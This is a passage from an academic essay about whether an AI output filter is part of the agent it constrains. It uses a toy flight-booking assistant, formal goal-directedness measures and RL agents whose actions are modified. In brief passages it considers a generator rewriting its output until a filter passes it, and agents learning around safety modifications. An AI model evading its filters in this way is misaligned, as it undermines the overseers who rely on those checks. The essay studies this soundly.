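Clark and Chalmers's coupled systems involve two-way interaction, as when Otto reads his notebook and writes in it. A blocking filter is coupled to the generator in one direction only, because the generator's proposal goes to the filter, the filter's verdict goes to the traveller, and nothing returns to the generator. In the resampling version, the generator receives only a request for another draw after a rejection.

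The generator and filter can easily be coupled more closely. Suppose the software passes the filter's rejection of A back to the generator, which then leaves A out of its next proposal. On the second try, the generator proposes B with probability 0.75 and C with probability 0.25. The overall chance of B is 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75, which is still 0.75, but the average number of tries falls from 2.5 to 1.6. Travellers would be offered each flight as often as before, only slightly faster, and could not tell from the offers that the generator was now receiving feedback from the filter.

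Feedback alone doesn't make the filter part of the agent, because agents get feedback from their surroundings too. A driver may slow down after being fined by a speed camera, but that doesn't make the camera part of the driver. What the generator does with the feedback seems to matter more. If it responds to a rejection by looking for a flight without a hidden fee, the filter works a bit like Otto's notebook. If it rewrites the description of A until one version passes, the filter is an obstacle to get around, even though the two are just as closely coupled.

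*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a formal test that defines agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In its diagram of a decision that a human can override, the agent's decision D affects the state of the world S only through X, the decision after any override. X is a chance variable, so it lies outside the agent, and the best rule for choosing D depends on how X works. For the booking assistant, D would be the proposal and X whatever the filter releases. The toy generator fails the test because it would still propose A 60% of the time whatever the filter did. Kenton and colleagues accept that most trained policies also fail, since they no longer change once training stops, and count the policy together with its training process as the agent. They also allow more than one correct boundary. In an actor-critic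 system, one part picks actions using another part's estimates of their rewards. A detailed diagram of this system shows two agents and a coarser one shows a single agent, and they consider both accurate.

### Shared filters and replaced filters

The travel company might also use the same filter for its hotel assistant and its car-rental assistant. It would be odd for three agents to share a part, which seems to be a reason to count the filter as part of their surroundings, like a customs office that inspects every exporter's parcels.

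But the same generator also serves thousands of travellers. If being shared put the filter outside the agent, it would put the generator outside as well. We can avoid this by counting runs instead of models, so that each conversation has its own run of the generator and of the filter. I suspect that the customs office seems external mainly because the exporters have no control over it. A filter that a regulator imposed on the company would seem external for the same reason, even if it served only one assistant and rejected the same flights.

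The booking company can also replace the filter overnight. Suppose the new one rejects B as well as A, so that C goes from a quarter of the resampling assistant's offers to all of them. If the filter is outside the agent, the agent is the same and has fewer flights it can sell, but if the filter is inside, either a new agent has replaced the old one or the old one has changed its mind about B. Otto can change his mind by correcting an entry in his notebook, but replacing the filter is like someone else rewriting the notebook. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe information that someone had planted there, and they decline to give a general answer.

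Developers routinely replace output filters. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with deliberately cautious classifiers that sometimes caught harmless requests, and planned to refine them after the launch. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company expected fewer false alarms as testing continued. If the classifiers were part of the agent, each update would give customers a slightly different agent.

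At the same time, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. It uses the same underlying model as Fable 5, with some of the safeguards lifted. In the launch announcement, Anthropic infers that Fable 5's alignment will be similar to that of Mythos 5 because they share a model. This treats alignment as a property of the generator and the filters as part of its surroundings, although the two names suggest two agents.

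### Chalmers on what users talk to

Nearly thirty years after the paper about Otto, Chalmers took up a similar question about chatbots in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. Hundreds of people had written to him about an AI that they thought had emerged from their long conversations with a language model. They often named it and believed it had projects of its own. Chalmers wanted to know what, if anything, these people were talking to.

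Chalmers says that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something with the belief, and he defines quasi-desires in the same way. This is close to Dennett's intentional stance, but Chalmers is only defining a new term, and he takes no position on what real beliefs are or whether the system has them. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes his warning that quasi-beliefs are "cheap". Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the apartment has quasi-beliefs about the apartment's shape and a quasi-desire to cover the floor. The generator and filter together therefore have quasi-desires, but so does the generator alone, and we still need to know which of them the user is talking to.

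Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list five requirements that Chalmers sets for an interlocutor. It must process the inputs and produce the outputs that it seems to, and it must last through the conversation. Its apparent beliefs and desires must be coherent, and the beliefs and desires that theorists ascribe to it must be the ones it appears to have. It must also be a single unified system.

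Chalmers tests four candidates for the interlocutor in a conversation with an AI. One is the model, the abstract function the trained network computes. It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently across conversations that no single set of beliefs and desires fits it. Another is the hardware, but one machine handles many conversations at once, and a single conversation may move between machines in New York, Texas and California. A third is a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on one conversation, regardless of the machines involved. It avoids both sets of problems, but a service can switch models halfway through a conversation, and Chalmers doesn't think this destroys the interlocutor.

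Chalmers therefore settles on the thread, a series of instances in which each receives the conversation so far from the one before. He treats this handover as a kind of memory and illustrates it with the television series *Severance*, in which one human body has two separate personalities. He sympathises with the view that memory and other psychological links make someone the same person over time, and a thread has such links. If threads had moral status, companies would be creating and ending enormous numbers of beings that matter morally.

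Taken literally, the definition of a thread includes only some filters. A filter that reads the whole conversation receives its history, as a member of the thread must. But if it silently passes or rejects drafts, no later instance receives anything from it, so the thread connects one generator run directly to the next and doesn't include the filter. If the filter's verdict and reasons go into the text that the generator reads next, the filter is part of the thread.

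Most of the five requirements favour the composite. Travellers never see the proposals for A, so the generator alone doesn't produce the outputs they receive. The system they deal with also appears to care about honest prices, and the generator doesn't behave that way without the filter. The composite is weakest on unity, because its parts were trained separately and can work against each other.

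### A conversation with two generators

Unlike the booking assistant's filter, the filters of Claude Fable 5 can change which model answers. Anthropic describes them as "separate AI systems" that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they detect one, they stop Fable 5 from responding, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is notified. According to Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback, but in the others a conversation can begin with one generator and continue with another.

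If a conversation switches to Opus 4.8 partway through, Chalmers thinks the user still has one interlocutor, provided that Opus 4.8 receives the conversation so far. Beckmann and Butlin disagree. As a language model reads and writes, it stores internal data about each fragment of text and consults them when it produces later fragments. Some of these data work like intentions. When researchers gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a second line that rhymed, they found that it represented the word "rabbit" before it began the line that ended with it. Another model cannot use the stored data, so it has to read the transcript and build its own. If a service switched models after the words "His hunger", the new model might plan to end the line with "habit" instead. The text would continue smoothly, but the original plan would be lost. Beckmann and Butlin conclude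 that such a conversation probably has several minds, one after another.

By this standard, an ordinary filter is outside the agent, because the generator never uses the filter's internal states. Even a probe that reads the generator's internal states usually doesn't change them.

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, defend a position closer to Chalmers's. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the lasting partner in a chat is an illusion, partly because different machines may process successive steps. Keeling and Street reply that the character exists in the conversation, where a user and one or more models sustain it together, so it can survive a change of model. This explains how the booking assistant could survive the switch to Opus 4.8, but it does little to settle whether the filter is part of the assistant.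 The filter helps to sustain the character by shaping what gets said, but so does the traveller, whom nobody considers part of the assistant.

Congdon thinks the thread is too large a unit. He expects, though he hasn't tested it, that two companies' models could alternate fragments and still produce a coherent answer. He suggests that if threads exist at all, each one is only a single fragment of text. Something that brief seems unable to have a goal such as selling a flight.

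Rerouting is also a problem for the constraint answer. Suppose that whenever the booking filter rejects A, the company passes the traveller to a second generator that favours cheap flights and offers B with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.8. The composite then offers B with probability 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42 and C with probability 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.58. It offers C more often than B, even though the main generator proposes B three times as often as C. If the company then retrained the main generator to propose A, the worst flight, only 20% of the time, with B at 60% and C at 20%, the composite would offer B 64% of the time and the company would earn more commission.

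Under the constraint answer, the composite has the generator's goals, but here there are two generators with different goals. Opus 4.8 takes no part in the large majority of Fable 5 sessions, which is at least some reason to attribute Fable 5's goals to the composite. That reason is missing in the booking example, where the second generator serves 60% of the travellers.

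## Why some goal can always be found, and how to tell an informative one

So far, a goal has counted as a candidate if it fits the booking assistant's behaviour. This is a very weak requirement, because some goal fits almost any behaviour, wherever we draw the assistant's boundary. "It wants commission from honest flights" is informative only if it explains the behaviour better than the many other goals that also fit, and better than a description without goals.

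### A goal for every deterministic policy

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives a mathematical version of Dennett's idea. It describes a system only by its policy. A theorist then attributes to the system a belief that it is in a particular environment. This environment responds to the system's actions with observations, and at each step it may also produce a success signal, which the system never sees. A policy is optimal for an environment if no other policy has a higher probability of at least one success. If the system's policy is optimal, the theorist can consistently say that the system believes it is in that environment and wants the success. The attributed environment combines a belief with a goal, and it need not resemble the real world.

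Suppose a simpler booking assistant always offers flight B. We can easily invent an environment for which this is the only optimal policy. At each step, the chance of success is 3/4 if every offer so far has been B, and zero otherwise. An assistant that keeps offering B is certain to succeed eventually, since the chance of failing n times in a row is (1/4)^n. Any other policy has some chance of making a different offer before its first success, and if it does, it can never succeed.

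This construction does not depend on B, so it works just as well for an assistant that offers A on Tuesdays or one that picks a flight by counting the letters in the traveller's name.

The construction doesn't work for a random policy. A random policy is a mixture of deterministic ones, and its chance of success is the average of theirs. At least one of them does as well as the average or better, so the random policy is never the only optimal one. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor et al., 2025) proves that a policy is uniquely optimal for some environment if and only if it is deterministic.

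In this framework, agents don't behave in a special way that would let us recognise them from outside, because a system is uniquely optimal for some goal exactly when it is deterministic. The invented goal amounts to "behave exactly as you do, or lose everything", so it is as useless for prediction as saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot yet be used to distinguish better goal attributions from worse ones.

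Requiring the attributed beliefs to change sensibly over time doesn't exclude such goals either. If a policy is optimal for an environment, it remains optimal after each step for an updated version of that environment. The update follows Bayes' rule, but the system must also assume it has not succeeded yet, because its actions no longer matter if it has.

### A random composite

The resampling assistant offers flight B with probability 0.75 and flight C with probability 0.25. If s(x) is the chance that selling flight x counts as a success, the assistant's chance of success on one booking is 0.75·s(B) + 0.25·s(C). This is the highest possible chance only if s(B) and s(C) are equal and s(A) is no higher. We can therefore describe the composite as having the goal of selling a flight without a hidden fee, but not as preferring B to C, because a seller with that preference would never offer C.

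The generator alone does worse on this test. It offers all three flights, so it is optimal only if all three are equally good, which would mean it has no preference among them. If we require strict optimality, we attribute the filter's aim to the composite but miss the generator's most noticeable feature, its bias toward commission. To attribute that bias to it, we have to allow for agents that choose imperfectly.

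One way to get a contrived goal even for the random composite is to count the seed of its random number generator as part of the system. Most software draws its "random" numbers from a deterministic procedure that starts from a seed, so including the seed makes the composite deterministic, and the theorem applies.

The other way is to limit the system's memory. In a classic puzzle, an absent-minded driver wants to take the second of many identical exits but cannot remember passing any. If the driver continues with probability p at each exit, the chance of success is p(1 − p). This is highest when p is one half, so the best policy for a driver without memory is random. Now suppose a booking assistant remembers no earlier customers, and its goal is to sell B to the first three customers and C to the fourth. If it offers B with probability p, its chance of success is p³(1 − p), which is highest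 when p is 0.75. Nobody would believe that an assistant that offers B with probability 0.75 has this goal, but its behaviour is the only optimal policy without memory for achieving it.

### Splitting behaviour into planner and reward

It is even easier to ascribe a goal to an agent if the agent can be imperfect. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied how a machine could learn what people want from what they do, given that people are often irrational. They split a policy into a reward function, which scores actions, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and limitations.

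Armstrong and Mindermann show that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward. Collecting more data doesn't help, because they already assume that the observer knows the policy perfectly.

Their setting uses deterministic policies, but the same thing happens with probabilities. All three splits below give B with probability 0.75 and C with 0.25. (In the second and third, A has a probability of less than one in a billion.)

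| Split | Reward for A, B, C | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Wants commission | 1.79, 1.10, 0 | Chooses in proportion to e^reward, but cannot choose A |
| Wants commission from fee-free flights | −20, 1.10, 0 | Chooses in proportion to e^reward among all three |
| Wants hidden fees and low commission | 20, −1.10, 0 | Chooses in proportion to e^(−reward), so it favours low rewards |

For B and C, the first two planners use e^1.10 (about 3) and e^0 (1), which gives the ratio of three to one. The third planner's double negation cancels out.

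The first split, which gives the constraint answer, puts the filter's effect in the planner as a limit on what the assistant can do. The second, which gives the new-objective answer, puts it in the reward as part of what the assistant wants. Both sides agree on the policy, so their dispute is partly about how to split it into a planner and a reward.

Choosing the simplest split of a policy into a planner and a reward does not identify the system's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces both. No pair can be much shorter than the policy it generates. But several absurd pairs are almost as short as the policy alone, such as a planner that ignores rewards combined with a reward of zero for everything. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward adds hardly anything to the length, so simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its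 opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, less rigorously, that the pair a sensible person would choose for a human is longer than the absurd ones, because it must record each of the person's biases and its strength. All this assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which a chosen pair is a single character. For the booking assistant, the first two splits are about equally long, because each has to exclude A once.

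People nevertheless agree fairly often about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", assumptions about rewards and rationality that nobody can derive from observation alone. In the assistant's case, assuming that a planner favours high rewards rules out the third split. Choosing between the first two requires another assumption, about whether the assistant could have sold A.

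### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

We can ask how much a goal helps us predict, rather than whether it fits. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces a score for this called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Under MEG, a decision is goal-directed toward a utility function to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming it optimises that function.

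An agent may be good or bad at pursuing its goal, so the hypothesis needs a prediction for every level of competence. For each average utility that an agent could achieve, MEG uses the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the agent. For one decision among n options, these policies have the form

q(x) = exp(β·u(x)) / Σ exp(β·u(y)),

where u is the utility function and β is a rationality parameter. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more and more reliably. If the system really chooses x with probability p(x), its score is

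MEG = max over β of Σ p(x) · [ log₂ q(x) − log₂ (1/n) ].

The first logarithm measures how well the goal predicts the choice, and the second measures how well a blind guess does. The score lies between 0 and log₂ n. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time, it scores 0.28 bits for wanting cheese, and if it always does, it scores 1 bit. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which make these 0.19 and 0.69.) A lectern has only one option, so it scores zero for every goal.

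MEG allows β to be negative, which describes a system that avoids what the utility function rates highly. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese gets the full 1 bit for the same utility function. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's performance is an accident. They mention that the score could be made negative when a system does worse than random, but they don't do this, for simplicity.

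A high MEG score can be trivial, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly its own outputs. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would not be very insightful. One remedy is to define utility over something else, which the investigator has to choose, such as where the mouse ends up. Another remedy they mention is to penalise complicated utility functions.

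Experiments with the measure used a small simulated world, a grid of 4 by 10 squares with the start in one top corner, the goal in the other and a cliff between them. Wind blows the agent toward the cliff 30% of the time. The first experiment took good policies and made them increasingly random. As the share of random moves rose from 10% to 90%, the score for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.008, in natural-logarithm units. The best score a neural network could find for any reward function fell from 26 to 0.09.

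In the second experiment, the policies were always optimal, but the number of goal squares increased from one to four. The true reward scored 37.8 with one goal square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. A policy's success is weaker evidence of a goal when many other policies would also succeed. The best-fitting reward still scored between 32 and 35, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal described this behavior better than the true reward did. So the highest-scoring goal can be narrower than the one somebody built the policy for.

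### Scoring the booking assistant

To score the resampling assistant, we set the utilities of the flights to the logarithms of the generator's odds, which are ln 6 for A, ln 3 for B and 0 for C. With β = 1, the formula then reproduces the generator's probabilities exactly, so these utilities favour the commission hypothesis as much as possible. The generator alone scores 0.29 bits for wanting commission.

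| Goal of the resampling assistant | Options that count | Score in bits, with β at least 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | B, C | 0.19 |
| Commission | A, B, C | 0 |
| No hidden fees | A, B, C | 0.58 |
| Commission from fee-free flights | A, B, C | 0.77 |

In the first row, β = 1 predicts the bookings exactly. The bookings have an entropy of 0.81 bits, which is 0.19 bits less than the 1 bit for a blind guess between two flights.

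In the second row, the assistant achieves an average utility of 0.75 × ln 3, or 0.82. A random choice among all three flights would achieve (ln 6 + ln 3 + 0) / 3, or 0.96. Because the assistant does worse than random, any positive β makes the predictions worse, and the best nonnegative value is β = 0. With negative values allowed, as in the published measure, β is about −0.25 and the score is about 0.025 bits. The model then treats commission as something the assistant slightly avoids, and wrongly predicts that it will sell C most often.

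In the last row, A has very low utility because of its fee. With β = 1 the prediction is again exact, but a blind guess among three flights has a loss of 1.58 bits, so the score is 0.77.

The 0.58-bit difference between the new-objective answer (0.77) and the constraint answer (0.19) comes entirely from counting A as an option, so it doesn't show that the new-objective answer is better. "No hidden fees" scores the same 0.58 bits by itself. About three quarters of the composite's score for honest commission therefore comes from avoiding A, which the filter does, and the remaining 0.19 bits come from preferring B to C, which the generator does. Whether the filter's part counts depends on whether the assistant could have chosen A, which is the boundary question again.

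The score of 0.77 is also unimpressive because it is the highest that any goal could get for these bookings. With a single decision, we can always get a perfect fit by setting the utilities to the logarithms of the observed probabilities. Defining utility over commissions instead of outputs doesn't prevent this here, because each flight on the route has a different commission. The score becomes informative if we fix the utilities in advance, say from the company's list of commissions, and then apply them to hundreds of routes.

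The exact utilities matter less for the blocking version, which refuses 60% of travellers. Suppose its options are B, C and a refusal, and that a refusal is worth no more than C. It then does worse than random choice whenever B is worth more than C. This agrees with the earlier finding that both seller descriptions predict the blocking version badly.

The scores can also reverse when the situation changes. If flight D replaces A and the filter catches D only 20% of the time, the goal of earning commission scores 0.22 bits with all three flights counted, while the goal of earning commission from fee-free flights scores nothing unless β is negative. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, since MEG measures prediction only in situations that occur. They suggest that true goals, unlike spurious ones, might predict behaviour across such changes. For the same reason, Kenton and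 colleagues require agents to adapt. A rock that happens to be the ideal size to block a pipe doesn't adapt, because it won't grow if somebody fits a wider pipe.

### Which goals and abilities to count

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) also criticize MEG. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, they argue that such scores only measure how well a formal model fits a system, so they cannot be objective measures of goal-directedness. One of their objections is that it is hard in general to distinguish a goal from the same goal with one more condition. For example, a tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. "Commission" and "commission from fee-free flights" also differ by one condition.

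I think this objection only partly succeeds. Once we fix the options, utilities and situations, anyone who calculates a goal's score will get the same number. But the results in the table depended mostly on those choices, which MEG doesn't specify.

Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that MEG treats everything outside the agent as chance. If two mice watch each other while looking for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation soon becomes intractable. The toy generator and filter don't have this problem because neither reacts to the other. They would be much more like the two mice if the generator learned from rejections and a company kept retraining the filter in response.

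A low score may also reflect a lack of ability. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that a language model agent navigating a grid made fewer optimal moves on larger grids, among more obstacles and farther from the goal. An agent that wanted to reach the goal but was less able to solve harder grids would show this pattern.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate the two by comparing an agent's performance with what it could achieve if it fully used its capabilities. An agent that fully uses them scores 1, random performance scores 0, and anything worse than random scores below 0. For the booking assistant, we would have to decide whether selling A is one of its capabilities, since the generator can propose A but the composite has never sold it. The resampling assistant's score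 for commission is negative if selling A counts as a capability and positive if it doesn't.

### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal with blind guessing, which is a weak baseline. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare goals with mechanical descriptions instead. In their terms, a device is a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, while an agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for it. They start with even odds that a system is an agent or a device, then update with Bayes' rule as they observe its behavior. The prediction for each hypothesis is an average over many possible devices or many possible goals, so a single device or goal that happens to fit adds little if the average also includes a great many that don't.

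They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The agents could have any of four goals, one for each balloon. The devices reacted only to the last move and the kind of cell ahead, which still allows about 10¹⁴ devices. When the triangle ran in circles, the method classified it as a device. The method classified it as an agent when it went straight to a balloon, and also when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned toward another, the method classified it as an agent only if agents were allowed to switch goals. After 100 random moves, neither the agent models nor the device models had predicted the moves well, and the probability of a device was 92%.

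In another test the triangle turned whenever it met a wall. Orseau and colleagues note that the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" is simpler and predicts the triangle's behavior better than saying it wants to avoid walls. Similarly, a filter that rejects every offer with the words "service charge" is better described by that rule than by a goal.

Their formulas are easy to apply to a log of 100 bookings on the original route, 75 of B and 25 of C. Describing the log takes 90 bits if a device produced it and 109 bits if the source was an agent that wants commission from fee-free flights, which favors the device by about 660,000 to 1. The agent formula gives a longer description because it assumes that an agent's mistakes are spread evenly over the other options. This agent should therefore sell A as often as C, but the log has no bookings of A. The description is slightly shorter,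 at 107 bits, for an agent that wants commission and gets it wrong every time. If A isn't an option, the two formulas become identical, and the agent and device descriptions both take 84 bits.

The result changes with more routes. Suppose the company serves 500 routes, the flight with the highest commission on each has a hidden fee, and we see one booking per route. The assistant sells the fee-free flight with the highest commission 375 times and the next one 125 times. A device with a separate row for each route can't use one route to predict another, and it needs 792 bits. The agent needs only 535. But if the device's input lists the flights in order of commission, the device needs one row for all the routes and only 418 bits. Whether the composite is an agent therefore depends on which inputs we allow a device to have.

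Orseau and colleagues consider the broadest definition of a device, which includes every computer program. Some of those programs are planners that pursue a goal, so a device description need be longer than an agent description by at most a fixed amount, the length of the planner. They discuss limiting the devices' computing time to restore the contrast between devices and agents. McGregor and colleagues see their theorem as a challenge to this whole approach, because if every deterministic policy is optimal for some goal, there is no separate class of non-agents to compare with. Orseau and colleagues avoid the problem in their experiment by allowing only four goals, but this makes the verdicts depend on which four are allowed.

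### Checking internal states for consistency

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that we know a machine's internal states and how they change, and ask whether we can consistently interpret those states as beliefs. They don't compare predictions. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent cannot see the full state of the world.) For the interpretation to work, each internal state must stand for a set of probabilities about some imagined world. Whenever an input arrives, the machine must move to a state that stands for the beliefs Bayes' rule prescribes, and its output must always be the best action given those beliefs and some imagined reward.

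One example is a machine whose internal state is a number between 0 and 1. It outputs "1" if the number is below 0.1188 and "2" otherwise. This rule looks arbitrary, but the machine passes the test if we interpret the number as its probability that a hidden switch in the imagined world is in the first of two positions.

The resampling assistant fails the test if its draws are truly random. Suppose it receives the same request twice in the same internal state, and chooses B once and C once. Under Bayes' rule its beliefs must be the same both times, and the test allows only one action for each set of beliefs. It can pass only if the imagined world is one in which the request could never have arrived, because the test places no demands on impossible inputs. The generator alone fails for the same reason, so the test doesn't favour either boundary.

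If we include the seed of the random numbers in the internal state, the assistant becomes deterministic and passes too easily. We can interpret each internal state as certainty that the imagined world is in a matching state, and let the reward go to whatever output the assistant gives there. Looking inside a system therefore doesn't rule out trivial goals if we may interpret its states however we like. (A stricter test would require an inner state that represents the goal and causes the behaviour.)

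Biehl and Virgo deliberately leave the choice of imagined world open to allow for agents with false beliefs. For example, an honest seller that always mistakes flight D for a fee-free flight could pass their test.

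## The generator's goals under constraint

Some goal fits almost any behaviour, but the constraint answer doesn't require a search for one, because it keeps whatever utility function already describes the generator. If the generator chooses from a menu of flights by some rule and utility function u, then on the constraint answer the composite applies the same rule and the same u to the flights that the filter passes. Removing the filter restores the full menu and leaves u unchanged. We can check this by observing how the composite chooses among the remaining flights, and how it chooses when the missing ones return.

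### Filtering as conditioning

The resampling filter leaves the choice among the remaining flights intact. Suppose the generator proposes flight x with probability g(x), and let G be the probability that a proposal passes. For any flight that passes, the earlier sum over successive tries becomes

g(x) · [ 1 + (1 − G) + (1 − G)² + … ] = g(x) / G.

This is the probability of x given that the proposal passes, so the filter conditions the generator's distribution on passing. For the booking assistant, G is 0.4, which again gives probabilities of 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C.

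Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, use the same formula for language models, where x is a whole text and the filter might check whether it is valid code. *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) calls the model's own distribution a prior and the filtered one a posterior, the statistical terms for probabilities before and after taking evidence into account, in this case the fact that the text passed. The average number of proposals is 1/G, which can be very large. Parys and colleagues mention tasks in which fewer than 1% of proposals pass.

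Conditioning also changes the generator's behaviour as little as possible. One measure of the change is the number of extra bits per booking needed to record the composite's bookings in a code designed for the generator's proposals. The conditioned policy needs log₂(1/G), or 1.32 bits, the fewest of any policy that never sells A. A composite that offered B and C equally often would need 1.53, and one that always offered B would need 1.74.

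Not every way of excluding A has this property. Many programs enforce a constraint during generation by deleting the forbidden continuations at each step and sampling from the rest. *AdapTrack* (2025) gives a formula for how this changes the odds between two valid texts. Suppose the booking generator writes the airline's name before the flight, and that A and C belong to North while B belongs to South. It writes "North" with probability 0.7 and then picks A six times out of seven. If the program deletes A after "North", only C is left, so the output is C with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. The composite now mostly sells the worst-paying flight, although the generator and the forbidden flight are the same as before.

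Parys and colleagues avoid this by also making the beginnings of forbidden texts less likely. Once their program had identified A as forbidden, it would lower the probability of "North" from 0.7 to 0.25, which restores B's probability to 0.75.

### The same odds from a shorter menu

In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed an axiom that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. Under this axiom, a diner who orders fish three times as often as pasta still does so when the kitchen runs out of steak. Someone who follows the axiom behaves as if each option had a fixed value and the probability of choosing it were its share of the total value of the available options.

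For the generator, the values could be 6 for A, 3 for B and 1 for C. On the full menu, they give probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. On a menu of B and C, they give 3/4 and 1/4, the same as the resampling assistant's probabilities. The composite therefore behaves like the same generator with a shorter menu, as the constraint answer requires. The logarithms of these values are the utilities used earlier to score the assistant's pursuit of commission.

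Any generator would pass this test, because dividing two probabilities by the same G never changes their ratio. A generator that favoured airlines with long names would also keep its odds behind the filter, and nobody would conclude that the composite was pursuing long names. The stable odds show that the filter has added no preference between B and C, but not that the generator had a goal in the first place.

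The result also depends on the filter either always passing or always blocking a given output. If it passed B 20% of the time and C 90% of the time, the odds of B to C would be 0.3 × 0.2 to 0.1 × 0.9, or two to three. C would then be more likely than B, and it would be misleading to call this the generator's goal under a limitation, because the filter would partly determine the ranking.

"The same generator with a shorter menu" can mean two things. The company could remove A from the list the generator sees, or it could let the generator choose from the full list and discard every A. The two methods give the same choice probabilities only if the generator itself obeys Luce's axiom. The generator that picks an airline first might well still choose North 70% of the time after A disappears from its list, and then sell C. People break the axiom too. A commuter who drives on half of all days and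 takes a red bus on the others won't drive less often once a blue bus starts running on the same route, though the axiom implies that he will.

For such a generator, the constraint answer is ambiguous. The two methods of removing flight A give different results, so either B or C could be the flight it "really" prefers once A is gone.

### Refusals

Among travellers who get an offer from the blocking version, B is still three times as common as C. The other 60% get a refusal. If we treat the refusal as another option, Luce's rule fits the assistant's behaviour only if a refusal has a value of 6, twice that of a sale of B. But a refusal earns no commission. Its value would also depend on which flight the filter rejected. On a route where the filter rejected only the worst-paying flight, the same refusal would be worth 1.

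The blocking version refuses when a seller with the generator's goal would offer B, so the exact form of the constraint answer is false for that version.

A defender of this answer can instead judge the system's goal by what it attempts. If someone tries a locked door and stays outside, we still say that he wants to get in. On this reading, the proposals show the composite's goal, and the refusals are failures to achieve it. This preserves the answer, but the generator makes all the attempts, and the traveller never sees them. It also makes the behaviour odd, because a person who finds the same door locked every morning eventually tries another one, while the toy generator keeps proposing A at the same rate indefinitely.

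### Virtual and empirical policies

Whether a generator would look for a way around its filter depends on how it was trained. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyzes this for reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its policy to get more of them. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, the agent's action in each state brings a reward and leads to a next state, which may depend partly on chance. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. The model assumes that the action the policy picks is the one that happens.

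Langlois and Everitt drop that assumption. Their "modified-action" process adds a function P(a | π, s), the probability that action a happens in state s if the agent's policy is π. They call π the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy. The booking generator's virtual policy is 0.6 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C. The resampling filter divides the probabilities of B and C by the 0.4 probability of passing, as in Langlois and Everitt's example of an action constraint, so the empirical policy is 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. With the blocking filter, the empirical policy includes refusals that the generator never proposed.

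Many learning algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after action a happens in state s. They look for estimates that satisfy

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ],

where r is the immediate reward, E stands for the average, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The policy then picks the action with the highest Q. Algorithms differ in what they put in for a′. If nothing modifies the actions, the choice makes no difference to the final policy, but with a filter in place it does.

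| Algorithm | What it uses for the next action | The problem it ends up solving |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one available | The task as if nobody modified actions |
| Virtual Sarsa | The one its policy would pick | The task as if nobody modified actions |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one that actually happens | A mixture that allows for modifications later but not now |
| Evolution strategy | Nothing, since it compares the total rewards of whole policies | The task with the modifications |

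Langlois and Everitt prove a proposition for each row. For the evolution strategy, it is almost true by definition, since a policy that gets the most actual reward is optimal for the modified process (Proposition 1). The result for Q-learning is more surprising, but its proof takes two lines. The equation that Q-learning solves doesn't contain the function P, so its solution is the best policy for a world without modifications, even though all the training included them (Proposition 2). The same is true of Virtual Sarsa (Proposition 3). In Empirical Sarsa, Q correctly describes what will happen if the agent keeps its policy and the modifications continue (Proposition 4). But the policy still picks its current action as if that action won't be modified, and in some processes no policy satisfies both conditions.

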